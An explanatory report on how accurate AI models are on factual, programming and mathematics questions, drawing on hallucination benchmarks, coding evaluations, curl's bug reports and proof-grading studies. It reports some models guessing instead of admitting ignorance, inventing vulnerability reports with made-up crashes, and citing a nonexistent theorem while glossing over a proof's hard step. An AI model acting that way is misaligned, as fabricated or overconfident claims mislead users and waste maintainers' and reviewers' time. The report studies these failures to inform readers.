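One example question in the grading instructions asks which county contained the 79-acre farm in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case. Another asks which Python command-line option does the same as a particular environment variable. A lawyer could know Arkansas contract law thoroughly and still not remember the county. The benchmark therefore measures recall of precise details, which is only part of what people want from a technical answer. It also counts every error equally, although a wrong county would usually matter much less to a client than a wrong filing deadline.

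The models get no search tool or documents. Their instructions are to give only the answer, with a note that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong one. Few people add such a note to their questions to ChatGPT, so a model may guess more in ordinary use than in this test.

Another model compares each reply with the answer key. Jackson and colleagues first used Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose grades matched human grades better than those of three other models, including GPT-5. The grading guide is strict and not always consistent. If the key gives a version of the NumPy library as "1.5.0", the reply "1.5" is marked wrong, though many programmers would accept it. A reply of 100.2 million is marked correct when the key is 100 million, but 28.1 million is marked only partially correct when the key is 28 million. These cases are probably too rare to affect the main results.

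### The first results

In the first results, from November 2025, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy of the 36 models, at 39%. Only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 gave more right answers than wrong ones.

The number of wrong replies can be calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rate. GPT-5 failed to give a fully correct answer to 61 questions in 100 and answered 81% of those 61 wrongly, or about 49. The table shows the same calculation for three other models. Its last column gives the percentage of definite answers, meaning those graded right or wrong, that were right.

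| Model, November 2025 | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate | Definite answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% | 54% |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | 42% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of all the models because it declined to answer most of the questions. Jackson and colleagues describe it as more reliable than others with similar accuracy, but when it gave a definite answer, it was right only 42% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-5. The last column is the relevant one for judging whether to believe a particular answer from a model.

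More capable models were not necessarily more reliable. Among models with freely downloadable weights, the larger ones answered more questions correctly but did not consistently guess less often. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than Kimi K2 Thinking, a newer model that did better on general tests.

Scores rose quickly after the benchmark's launch. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached a net score of 13 and beat Grok 4's accuracy by 14 points. It must have answered about 53% of the questions correctly and 40% incorrectly, so most of the improvement came from more correct answers. By spring 2026, GPT-5.5 led Artificial Analysis's accuracy ranking with 57%.

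OpenAI's next large gain came mainly from guessing less. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that, at maximum effort, the hallucination rate was 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. If both models had answered 57% of the questions correctly, wrong answers would have fallen from about 40 in 100 questions to 22.

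### Version 1.1 and the current models

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models, along with the 600 it had published in 2025, which developers could have used in training. It also corrected ambiguous or mistaken questions, added new ones, and switched the grader to GPT-5.6 Luna.

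Most models score lower on version 1.1 than on the original, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable. At the start of November the leaderboard on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page showed Claude Fable 5.1 with the best accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. The difference between those figures is the share of wrong answers, 22%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. If C is its percentage of right answers and W its percentage of wrong ones, then

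C − W = 54 and W = 0.11 × (100 − C)

which gives C = 58.6 and W = 4.6. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) puts its hallucination rate at 50%, so the same method works for it.

| Model, version 1.1 | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Net score | Definite answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58.6 | 4.6 | 36.8 | 54 | 93% |
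| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65.3 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 48 | 79% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 | 76% |

With 3,000 questions, the margin of error for Fable 5.1 is about 1.7 points on accuracy and 3 points on net score. Opus 5.5's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 could easily be due to chance, but Carbon's lead over both is too large for chance to explain.

These results address the common complaint that published error rates describe outdated models. When Jackson and colleagues announced the benchmark, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly. A year later, on a harder set of questions, Fable 5.1 gave about three right answers for every wrong one, and Carbon gave about thirteen. The 2025 finding is now badly out of date as a description of the best models.

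Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the latest figures for GPT. At maximum effort, GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol 55%. This rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of replies that were not fully right, so Astra's overall error rate is much lower. Astra ranked second in accuracy, behind only Claude Fable 5.2. If that ranking includes Fable 5.1, Astra got at least 68% of the questions right. In that case, at most 32% of its replies were not fully right and at most 19% were wrong answers, so at least 78% of its definite answers were right.

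### Knowing more or guessing less

Fable 5.1 gave about nine more right answers per hundred questions than Carbon, and 17 more wrong ones. Which of them is more useful depends on what an error costs. If a right answer is worth one point, the two models draw level when a wrong answer costs 0.54 points:

68 − 22 × 0.54 ≈ 58.6 − 4.6 × 0.54

Carbon scores higher than Fable 5.1 whenever a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. With a penalty of nine points for each wrong answer, which suits someone who needs 90% confidence, Carbon scores about 17 and Fable 5.1 scores −130. Fable 5.1 is better for someone collecting ideas they will check anyway. Google at first offered Carbon only to selected users, so most people could not choose it.

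Yona and colleagues argue that abstaining wastes right answers. Their simulated model had to withhold 39 right answers per hundred questions to avoid about 20 wrong ones. Carbon gave 17 fewer wrong answers than Fable 5.1 and only nine fewer right ones. The comparison is loose because the two models have different knowledge, but it suggests that Carbon is better than the simulated model at distinguishing questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

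A cautious model can still leave many questions unanswered. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, 4%, but ranked no higher than third on net score, so it answered at most 48% of the questions correctly. Users would have had to look up the other answers elsewhere, whether the model lacked the facts or withheld answers it could have given.

More reasoning adds little to factual recall once a model is reasoning at length. Fable 5.1 scored 68% at its maximum reasoning setting and 67% at the next setting down.

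### Differences between subjects

In the first results, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led both in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. A model's rank in one subject could differ a good deal from its overall rank. Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

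These comparisons show which model is best within a subject, but not whether GPT is better at medicine than at law, because Artificial Analysis scales its published scores separately for each subject, from the worst model to the best. Raw scores wouldn't show this either, because nobody has established that the legal and health questions are equally hard for specialists. Legal questions are often about a particular section of a law or a particular case, while a health question may be about how many arteries cross the rim of the pelvis.

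Version 1.1 also averages only 71 questions per topic, so a score of 68% on one topic has a margin of error of about 11 points. A tax adviser who chooses a model by its taxation score alone could easily pick the wrong one.

The sources were in English, many of them from the United States and Britain, so a good score in law is weak evidence of accuracy on German or Brazilian law. Of the original questions with a clear date, more than 98% could also have been answered before 2025, which makes them quite different from a question about last month's software release.

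### With search or a document to hand

ChatGPT can search the web, so it can often find facts that the model can't recall. But it must first detect that it needs a fact and then choose the right search terms. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question about MCP, which in AI software stands for Model Context Protocol. If the model interprets it as "Multi Client Persistence", it will search for the wrong thing, and even a good search engine won't correct the mistake.

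A system that searches only when the model can't give a definite answer will miss the model's wrong answers. Suppose the search finds the right answer 80% of the time. Carbon's accuracy would rise from 59% to 88%, because it leaves 37% of the questions open. Fable 5.1 would reach only 76%, because the system would never look up the 22% it gets wrong. Searching before every answer avoids this problem but takes longer and costs more.

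GDP.pdf, a benchmark from Surge AI, measures how well models use long professional documents they already have. Artificial Analysis gives each model the full text of the documents, which total 4,592 pages across 100 tasks in ten professional fields. The model attempts every task five times, without browsing. An attempt passes only if it meets all of the task's criteria, about 13 on average.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Gemini 4 Neon passed 33.4% of its attempts at high effort, in line with the best scores so far, and Carbon passed 28.4%. The share of what Neon wrote that was wrong can be lower than two thirds, because an attempt fails if it misses a single criterion. If failures were independent and every task had 13 criteria, a model that met 92% of them would pass about a third of its attempts. If failures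 cluster in the harder tasks, the share of criteria met would be lower. An attempt also fails if it leaves out a required point, even if every statement in it is true. Someone who needs a complete answer from a long document should still expect to find something missing or wrong in most replies to tasks this hard.

Neon passed only 28.0% of the tasks at an even higher effort setting. That drop may be due to chance because there were just 100 tasks, but it doesn't support the idea that more reasoning always helps.

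GDP.pdf is a weaker test of whether an answer is faithful to its source, because its model grader, like those in AA-Briefcase, has no access to the source documents.

Artificial Analysis runs two other tests that close this gap in law and medicine. The legal software company Harvey wrote the 120 private tasks in Harvey LAB-AA, which cover 24 areas of legal practice. Three model graders check each piece of work against its source documents. Any material hallucination reduces the score for the whole task to zero. A client might likewise consider a brief worthless if it contained one invented precedent.

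MLCR-AA has 60 questions about long, fragmented medical records of the kind that insurers review. An answer passes only if at least two of three model graders find that it is complete and does not contradict the record. Both requirements penalize errors more heavily than a plain percentage of correct statements would.

### How people do on hard questions

AA-Omniscience has no human baseline, so we can't tell from Fable 5.1's 68% whether it would score above or below a specialist. Nobody is an expert in all 42 topics, so a fair comparison would need specialists in each one, who would answer once from memory and once with their usual reference works. Their scores from memory would show how the models' recall compares with theirs, and their scores with reference works would be closer to what a client gets from a professional.

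GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, so guessing would score 25%. Experts with PhDs got 65% right, according to Artificial Analysis, and skilled people from outside the field got 34% even with web access. Some of the experts' apparent errors may be faults in the questions or the answer key. Even so, a model that gets a fifth or a quarter of very hard questions wrong is not obviously worse than a human expert on questions of similar difficulty.

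The non-experts' result also shows that web access made up for little of their missing expertise on hard questions. A person who checks GPT's answer in an unfamiliar field has the same handicap. GPQA uses questions meant to be unanswerable by web search, though, so people would do much better at looking up an ordinary fact.

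## Measured accuracy on programming questions

AA-Omniscience measures recall of facts, but programmers more often ask why their code fails or how to get something done, and a reply helps only if it fits their case. The most widely quoted measurement of such replies is a Purdue University study, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024). It put 517 Stack Overflow questions to ChatGPT in 2023 and found incorrect information in 52% of the answers.

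### The Purdue study

Kabir and colleagues drew their questions from a March 2023 copy of the site. They took roughly equal numbers of conceptual, how-to and debugging questions, and balanced the sample by view count and by whether the question was posted before or after ChatGPT's release. They pasted each question's title, text and tags into a new conversation with the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and kept the first answer.

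Two of the researchers labelled the answers sentence by sentence, checking them against the accepted human answer, official documentation and tutorials. They agreed poorly on their first 20 answers, with a kappa of 0.45 (Fleiss's version, which suits sentences with several labels). They rewrote their criteria until kappa reached 0.83 on 20 new answers, then divided the remaining answers between them. The labelling took about 216 hours.

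An answer counted as correct only if no sentence in it contained an error. The errors in the 52% of answers that failed fell into four kinds, and some answers had more than one kind.

| Kind of error | Share of incorrect answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 54% | Described the benefits of encapsulation when asked how to use public and private access in C++ |
| Factual | 36% | Claimed that a function solves a problem when it doesn't |
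| Code | 28% | Kept decreasing a variable in a loop until the program divided by zero |
| Terminology | 12% | Put the heading "perl" above Python code |

Only 2% of the code errors were syntax errors. Wrong logic accounted for 48% and misused or invented functions and libraries for 39%, so most of the faulty code looked like normal code. The conceptual errors differ from the missing facts that AA-Omniscience detects, because ChatGPT often had the relevant knowledge but answered a different question from the one asked.

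The answers were also long. Kabir and colleagues judged 77% of them to contain repeated, irrelevant or unnecessary material. But 65% covered every part of the question and gave a complete solution.

The type of question made almost no difference to correctness. Errors appeared in 55% of answers to debugging questions, 53% for how-to questions and 52% for conceptual ones. The error rate varied more with a question's popularity and age. It was 45% for the most viewed questions and 58% for the least viewed, and 47% for questions from before ChatGPT's release and 58% for later ones. Kabir and colleagues attribute these differences to how much the training data contained about each topic.

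Weighting the results by views would bring the 52% down towards 45%, because a few popular questions attract most of the site's readers. But that may be the wrong weighting for ChatGPT, because programmers who can find a popular answer with a quick search have less reason to ask a chatbot. The 58% for obscure questions may therefore have been closer to what users got.

### What the programmers noticed

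Kabir and colleagues also had twelve programmers, eleven of them students, compare ChatGPT's answers to eight of the questions with human ones. Both answers had the same format, and the participants did not know which was which. They could search the web and run code, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. Each got through about five questions in the 20 minutes allowed.

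The twelve participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and they overlooked the errors in incorrect answers 39% of the time. Seven of the twelve said that clear, thorough explanations had made them believe a wrong answer. This happened even though all of them tested code from at least one answer. Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between knowing a topic and spotting the errors, but twelve people are too few to rule one out.

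The 39% is a rough figure. It probably rests on about 35 judgements, since the participants made 56 comparisons and ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions wrongly. That gives a margin of error of at least 16 percentage points.

Of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred, 77% were wrong, but somebody choosing without reading would have done nearly as badly, because about 63% of the ChatGPT answers on offer were wrong. Participants preferred a ChatGPT answer only about 20 times, so the difference could easily be chance.

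### Why the 52% is out of date

The figure probably still circulates because it is simple and comes from a careful, peer-reviewed study. The abstract also attributes it to "ChatGPT" without naming GPT-3.5, and ChatGPT has since run on many other models. The model was already old when the paper appeared in May 2024, so readers who check only the publication date will think the result is newer than it is. Few researchers are likely to spend another 216 hours repeating the study for each new model.

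People who repeat the 52% figure also tend to change its meaning. An answer with working code and one misused term counts toward the 52%, even though a programmer could use it as it stands. Kabir and colleagues noticed that some answers were mostly wrong while others had only a few faulty lines. Yet they conclude that ChatGPT produces incorrect answers more than half the time, which sounds as if less than half of its answers are useful. The study did not measure how many answers a programmer could use.

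Kabir and colleagues gave the newer GPT-4 a random 21 of the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and it answered 6 correctly. If GPT-4 also kept all of GPT-3.5's correct answers, its error rate on the full set would have been about 37%. With so few questions, the share that GPT-4 corrected could be anywhere from 14% to 50%. GPT-3.5 might also have corrected a few on a second attempt.

GPT-4 is itself several generations old. The leading models now reason before they reply, and as coding agents they can read a whole project, run their code and fix what fails. GPT-3.5 had to answer in one pass from the text of the question. Its 52% figure is evidence about the free chatbot of early 2023 and how easily readers then missed its mistakes.

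Updating the figure fairly for a current model would require questions from the past few months, because the accepted answers to the original 517 have been public for years.

### How the grading standard changes the result

*LLMs and Stack Overflow discussions* (Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh, 2025) used a different standard on models from the same period. It used software to measure how closely answers to Stack Overflow questions from GPT-3.5 and Meta's small LLaMA-2 7B resembled the accepted answers in wording and meaning. GPT-3.5's answers were closer than LLaMA's. Both models did well in most areas but had more trouble with frameworks and libraries, the ready-made code that programmers build on. These change from version to version, so an answer that was right two years ago may now fail.

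Similarity to a human answer is much easier to measure than correctness, but the Purdue results show that the two can differ widely. Kabir and colleagues found that 78% of ChatGPT's answers were inconsistent with the human answer in some way, while only 52% contained an error. At least 26% of all the answers therefore differed from the human one and were still correct, which is more than half of the correct answers. Such differences are possible because debugging problems often have several valid fixes. A wrong answer can also be very similar to the accepted one. For example, a command with a single wrong option may delete the wrong files.

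### Current models on real tasks

The newest results come mostly from tests that have a model complete a task in an existing codebase rather than answer a forum question. The Kotlin programming language's website ranks coding agents on realistic engineering tasks (Kotlin, 2026). On 20 November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led, resolving 75.3% of tasks. GPT-6 Astra resolved 70.7% at an average cost of $3.13 per task, and GPT-6.1 Sol resolved 70.0% at $0.55.

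Tests of Claude Fable 5.1 show how much measured accuracy depends on the choice of tasks. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested it on Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents results on private code licensed from companies, with tasks including billing, taxes and moving customers to a new system.

| Test | Tasks | Resolved by Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
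| Rails, September 2026 | 21 tasks, 63 runs in total | 92% |
| Kotlin, November 2026 | Engineering tasks in Kotlin | 73.7% |
| Real-SWE, September 2026 | 10 tasks in private company code | 38.8% |

The Rails tasks may be easier than the Kotlin tasks, so the scores don't show that Fable 5.1 is better at Ruby than at Kotlin. The tests at the top and bottom of the table are also very small. If each task counts only once, the 95% interval is about 73% to 98% for Rails and 16% to 68% for Real-SWE.

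Even so, the gap between those two results is probably real. Public code gives a model many examples to learn from, whereas a company's billing rules may be written down only in its own code. A programmer working on a large private system can expect results closer to the bottom of the table than the top.

### Passing the tests and being accepted

Many coding benchmarks count a task as done when the new code passes automated tests. In a real project, a programmer usually submits the change as a pull request, and a maintainer, who is partly responsible for the project, decides whether to merge it into the main code. The maintainer also cares whether the change is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves the rest of the program working.

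METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares passing a benchmark's tests with meeting maintainers' standards for merging code. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, without knowing who or what had written each change. To see how strict the reviewers were, METR also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before.

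The reviewers accepted only 68% of those human changes, so rejection alone does not prove that a change is bad. The table compares the human changes with the AI changes that passed the tests. The AI figures are calculated from METR's averages across the five models.

| Maintainer's judgement | AI changes that passed the tests | Human changes |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% of the way to being acceptable | about 57% | about 85% |
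| Accepted as it stood | about 37% | 68% |

Dividing 37% by 68% gives 55%, so METR concludes that roughly half of the test-passing changes would not be merged, even after allowing for strict reviewers. The adjustment is uncertain because it depends on only 47 human changes, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. If the reviewers' true acceptance rate for human work were 54% or 80%, both of which fit the data, the adjusted figure would be 69% or 46%.

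About 43% of the AI changes were far from acceptable, compared with about 15% of the human ones, even though all of those AI changes had passed their tests. Some broke other code or failed to fix the reported problem. Others worked but were badly written, which METR found more often with GPT-5 than with the Claude models. Although programmers often complain that AI code is almost right, the AI and human changes differed less in the share that were close to acceptable but not accepted, at about 20% and 17%.

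The comparison was unequal. Human contributors usually get comments and a chance to revise, while the models had one attempt, and METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the style faults. The reviewers also overlooked missing tests, which favored the models. The newest model in the review dates from September 2025, so the 55% is a poor estimate for today's models. The lesson about benchmarks is more durable, because test suites still can't measure how easy code is to maintain.

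Tests can also reject valid solutions because developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change rather than every equally valid alternative, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains. This was rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 issues and found a valid fix for only one of those issues.

### FrontierCode

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that judges code by the standards of a project's maintainers. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, released the first version in June. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also listed the faults that would make them refuse a change. A solution with any of these faults scores zero, while other solutions earn points for the criteria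 they meet.

Automatic checks cover much of the grading. One runs the tests the model wrote on the original, faulty code. They should fail, because a test that passes on that code can't detect the fault. Another checks that the model changed only what it needed to. A language model grades style and readability, so that part of the score is subject to the biases of model graders.

In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. It sent only the first line of each long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was correct, but the maintainer's stricter criteria ruled this out because the warnings would be split between two places if somebody later changed where the function sends its text.

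Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark on 27 October. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1, and it has 43% more criteria that can make a solution fail. Some of these criteria require the model to infer what the request left out, such as the need to fix the same bug in a second place.

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 |
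|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 each lost about ten points, while the other three models lost 19 to 27. Models that perform similarly on smaller, better-specified tasks can therefore differ a lot on large, vaguely specified ones.

Astra's 42.8% is its average score, not the share of its solutions that a maintainer would merge. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition separately reports a pass rate, the share of solutions with no disqualifying fault. The pass rate can't be lower than the average score, because a failed solution earns no points and a passing one earns at most full marks. If Astra's passing solutions earned 85% of the points on average, about half of its solutions passed.

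The standard is also higher than the one real projects apply. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because reviewers had found subtle faults in the merged change. In one case, an automated audit found a security hole in the merged change. METR's reviewers rejected about a third of the human-written changes they saw, so experienced programmers would probably also score well below 100% on these tasks.

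### Bug reports to curl

A bug report is a technical answer that somebody has to check, and the maintainers of curl have checked many. curl is a free program and code library for transferring data, with billions of installations. In September 2025 the project was getting three or four security reports a week. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that only "a small fraction" turned out to be real vulnerabilities. Most of the others didn't describe a security problem, and the team quickly closed them.

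Language models invented many of the vulnerability reports from that period. The slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), describe one in which the blamed function, the crash, the debugging session and the memory contents were all made up. On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports.

By October 2026 the reports were much better. Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026) objects to calling them "slop" because they are "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy". Better models are probably the main reason, but ending the rewards also removed the incentive to send junk. Some of the best reports come from specialists who check what their tools find. The security firm Aisle, whose engineers work this way, accounts for 35 published curl vulnerabilities in about a year, according to Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026).

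A report can be accurate without describing a vulnerability, and the valid share is much smaller when only vulnerabilities count. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) gives Aisle's own account of a round in August. The firm had sent 29 reports before curl finished reviewing them, and six became published vulnerabilities. If all six came from those 29 and no more followed, the share was 21%.

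A busy week in October suggests something similar. *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, Stenberg recorded about ten new reports a day and thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for release. Thirteen out of about 70 reports that week would be about 19%, though some of the thirteen may have come from earlier weeks and some new reports may still have been undecided.

Many of the remaining reports are still useful. Stenberg describes AI in his slides as great at finding bugs but weak at understanding security context, so a report may correctly identify a fault that is worth fixing even though no attacker could exploit it. Other reports are duplicates, because several people run the same tools on the same code. Each report takes the team hours or days to assess, and the better ones take longer because nobody can dismiss them at a glance.

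The volume of reports has grown along with their quality. Ten reports a day is about twenty times the rate of September 2025. In early November, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects, which curl had joined, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). The service rated 44 of them low severity and one medium. Since 26 October, curl has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public and kept only the serious ones private.

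AI tools also miss things. On 24 August, Stenberg mentioned that neither Anthropic's Mythos nor OpenAI's Codex Security could find anything more in curl. Aisle sent its 29 reports within about a day. A clean result from one AI tool is therefore weak evidence that code is secure.

AI-assisted code submitted to curl varies more in quality than the bug reports do. Stenberg described a steep rise in such pull requests during the autumn of 2026 and said their quality was "not always top notch". He suspects that some contributors paste in long AI-written explanations because they don't understand their own changes. curl now limits each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI.

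## Measured accuracy on mathematics and research problems

Most of the bug reports that curl receives are now accurate, but only a minority describe a vulnerability. Mathematical output can also be correct without being useful. A model may reach the right number through faulty reasoning, or give a valid proof of something other than the intended problem. An evaluator therefore has to measure three shares separately: short answers that are right, proofs that hold, and output that a mathematician would want.

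The best models now score close to the maximum on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard problems with short answers that a program can check. Such a score doesn't show whether the working was sound. For example, a model asked for the largest possible size of some arrangement can work out the small cases, spot a pattern and give the right number without being able to prove it. The number may be enough for an engineer who can test it, but a mathematician who wants to build on the result needs the proof.

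Models can also write full proofs for contest problems. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and a Google DeepMind model got the same score, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). But contest setters know that a strong student can solve each problem in hours, and nobody knows that in advance about a research problem.

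### The 700 Erdős problems

Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In December 2025 a team at Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems then listed there as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reported the agent's failures as well as its successes, which was unusual at the time.

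The team could not read 700 proofs, so it first used Aletheia's verifier, a model that checks proofs in ordinary language, which passed 212 responses as possibly correct. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly cut these to 27. Experts examined the 27 closely and consulted outsiders when they couldn't tell whether a result was new. The paper credits 18 of its authors with mathematical contributions. The team gave a definite verdict on 200 of the 212 responses and marked the other 12 as ambiguous.

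| Verdict | Responses | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 200 responses, 63 (31.5%) were technically correct, but four fifths of those were mathematically empty. Usually Aletheia had misinterpreted a technical term because it had not been given the website's conventions, and the misread problem was often trivial. Sometimes the listed problem was faulty. For example, Aletheia solved a non-trivial version of problem 75, and outside experts then found that Erdős had misstated the question in his own paper.

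Only four of the 13 good answers appeared to be new, and two of those solved only part of a problem. Aletheia had found published solutions for five others, and it worked out solutions for the remaining four that later turned up in the literature. Feng and colleagues thought none of the four new results was worth a research paper by itself. They had earlier counted nine new results, but the number fell as they and others kept searching old papers. That search took them longer than checking the proofs.

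Five mathematicians disagreed about whether to accept Aletheia's original solution to problem 1051. Four accepted it, but one rejected it because a key step appealed to "standard comparison theorems" without proving anything. Further debate did not settle the disagreement.

People have summed up this study as 13 successes in 700 attempts, or about 2%. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) objects that the 13 include solutions Aletheia only looked up, so the 2% is not a success rate for proofs. The 700 is also doubtful because it relies on the website's labels, where "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and didn't find one. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten of the "open" problems.

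The objection is right, though 13 is still a reasonable count of useful answers, because a mathematician who needs a result is glad to learn that someone proved it in 1981. The four are the better measure of how often Aletheia could prove something new, which is about 0.6% of the listed problems. The 31.5% covers only responses that Aletheia's verifier had already approved. If the other 488 were all wrong, 9% of the full 700 were technically correct.

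These rates are for an agent from a year ago. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 200 conjectures, each drawn at random from a different recent mathematics paper. The conjectures went first to GPT-5.6 Sol, then the unresolved ones went to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and those still unresolved went to GPT-6 Astra Pro. Together the models produced 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. A fresh run of the same model approved 84% of these, or about 105 of the 200 conjectures. The median cost per attempt was less than $2.

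That looks far better than the Erdős result, but no expert graded the proofs. At least 137 of the 212 responses that Aletheia's verifier accepted were flawed. Newer models are probably better checkers, though nobody has measured how much better on these conjectures. Some of the counterexamples also relied on loose wording. One was the trivial group, which has a single element, and another was a graph with a single point. The mathematicians who posed those conjectures probably meant to exclude such cases, so these counterexamples help them fix the wording but don't show whether the intended conjecture is true.

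### First Proof

Mathematicians set up the First Proof project to measure how often models can prove results that researchers need. Each problem came up in the work of a contributor who has solved it but not published the solution. Evaluators therefore know that a solution exists and that no model has had access to it.

In the informal February 2026 round, the organizers posted ten problems, gave everyone a week and did no formal grading. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten, and *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) concluded from expert feedback that at least five of its proofs were probably correct. OpenAI at first believed a sixth proof, for problem 2, was correct too, but outside mathematicians found it wrong. The model had expert help in getting these results, since OpenAI's staff suggested retrying promising strategies, asked it to expand some proofs and, for some problems,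 picked the best of several attempts. Across all participants, models solved at least six problems, according to Moskowitz's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, but some of the solutions were almost impossible to check.

For the June round, the organizers ran ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three university harnesses themselves, with no human help and a 24-hour limit. The harnesses call commercial models many times and have them check each other's work. The four systems produced 39 solutions. Two or three expert referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it, and the editors then rated it essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. A solution passed if it needed at most minor revisions, meaning that the referee trusted any competent mathematician in the field to fix its flaws without a second review.

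The scores below are counts of the decisions that Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, published for each solution.

| System, June 2026 | Flawless or minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
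| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Most people quoted the finding that seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. This overstates what any one user could expect, because no single system passed on more than six. Only 17 of the 39 solutions (44%) passed, and only five were essentially flawless. Technical failures made two of the scores slightly unfair. ProofCouncil submitted nothing on problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors, and timeouts corrupted part of the Momus run.

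Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives ProofCouncil a score of six or seven and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro four or five, because some solutions fell close to the referees' line between minor and major revisions. These pass rates may understate how often the systems would prove an average lemma in a research paper, because the organizers chose problems that several cheaper models had failed in short trials.

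In the failed proofs, the systems typically wrote out the routine steps meticulously but gave little detail on the hard one, often using a phrase such as "standard arguments" or citing a paper that did not contain the claim. On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to a numbered proposition in an earlier paper by the problem's author. The paper has no such theorem, so the short proof that followed was worthless even though its reasoning was valid. ProofCouncil spent $951 on the same problem and also failed, but it labelled its proof incomplete.

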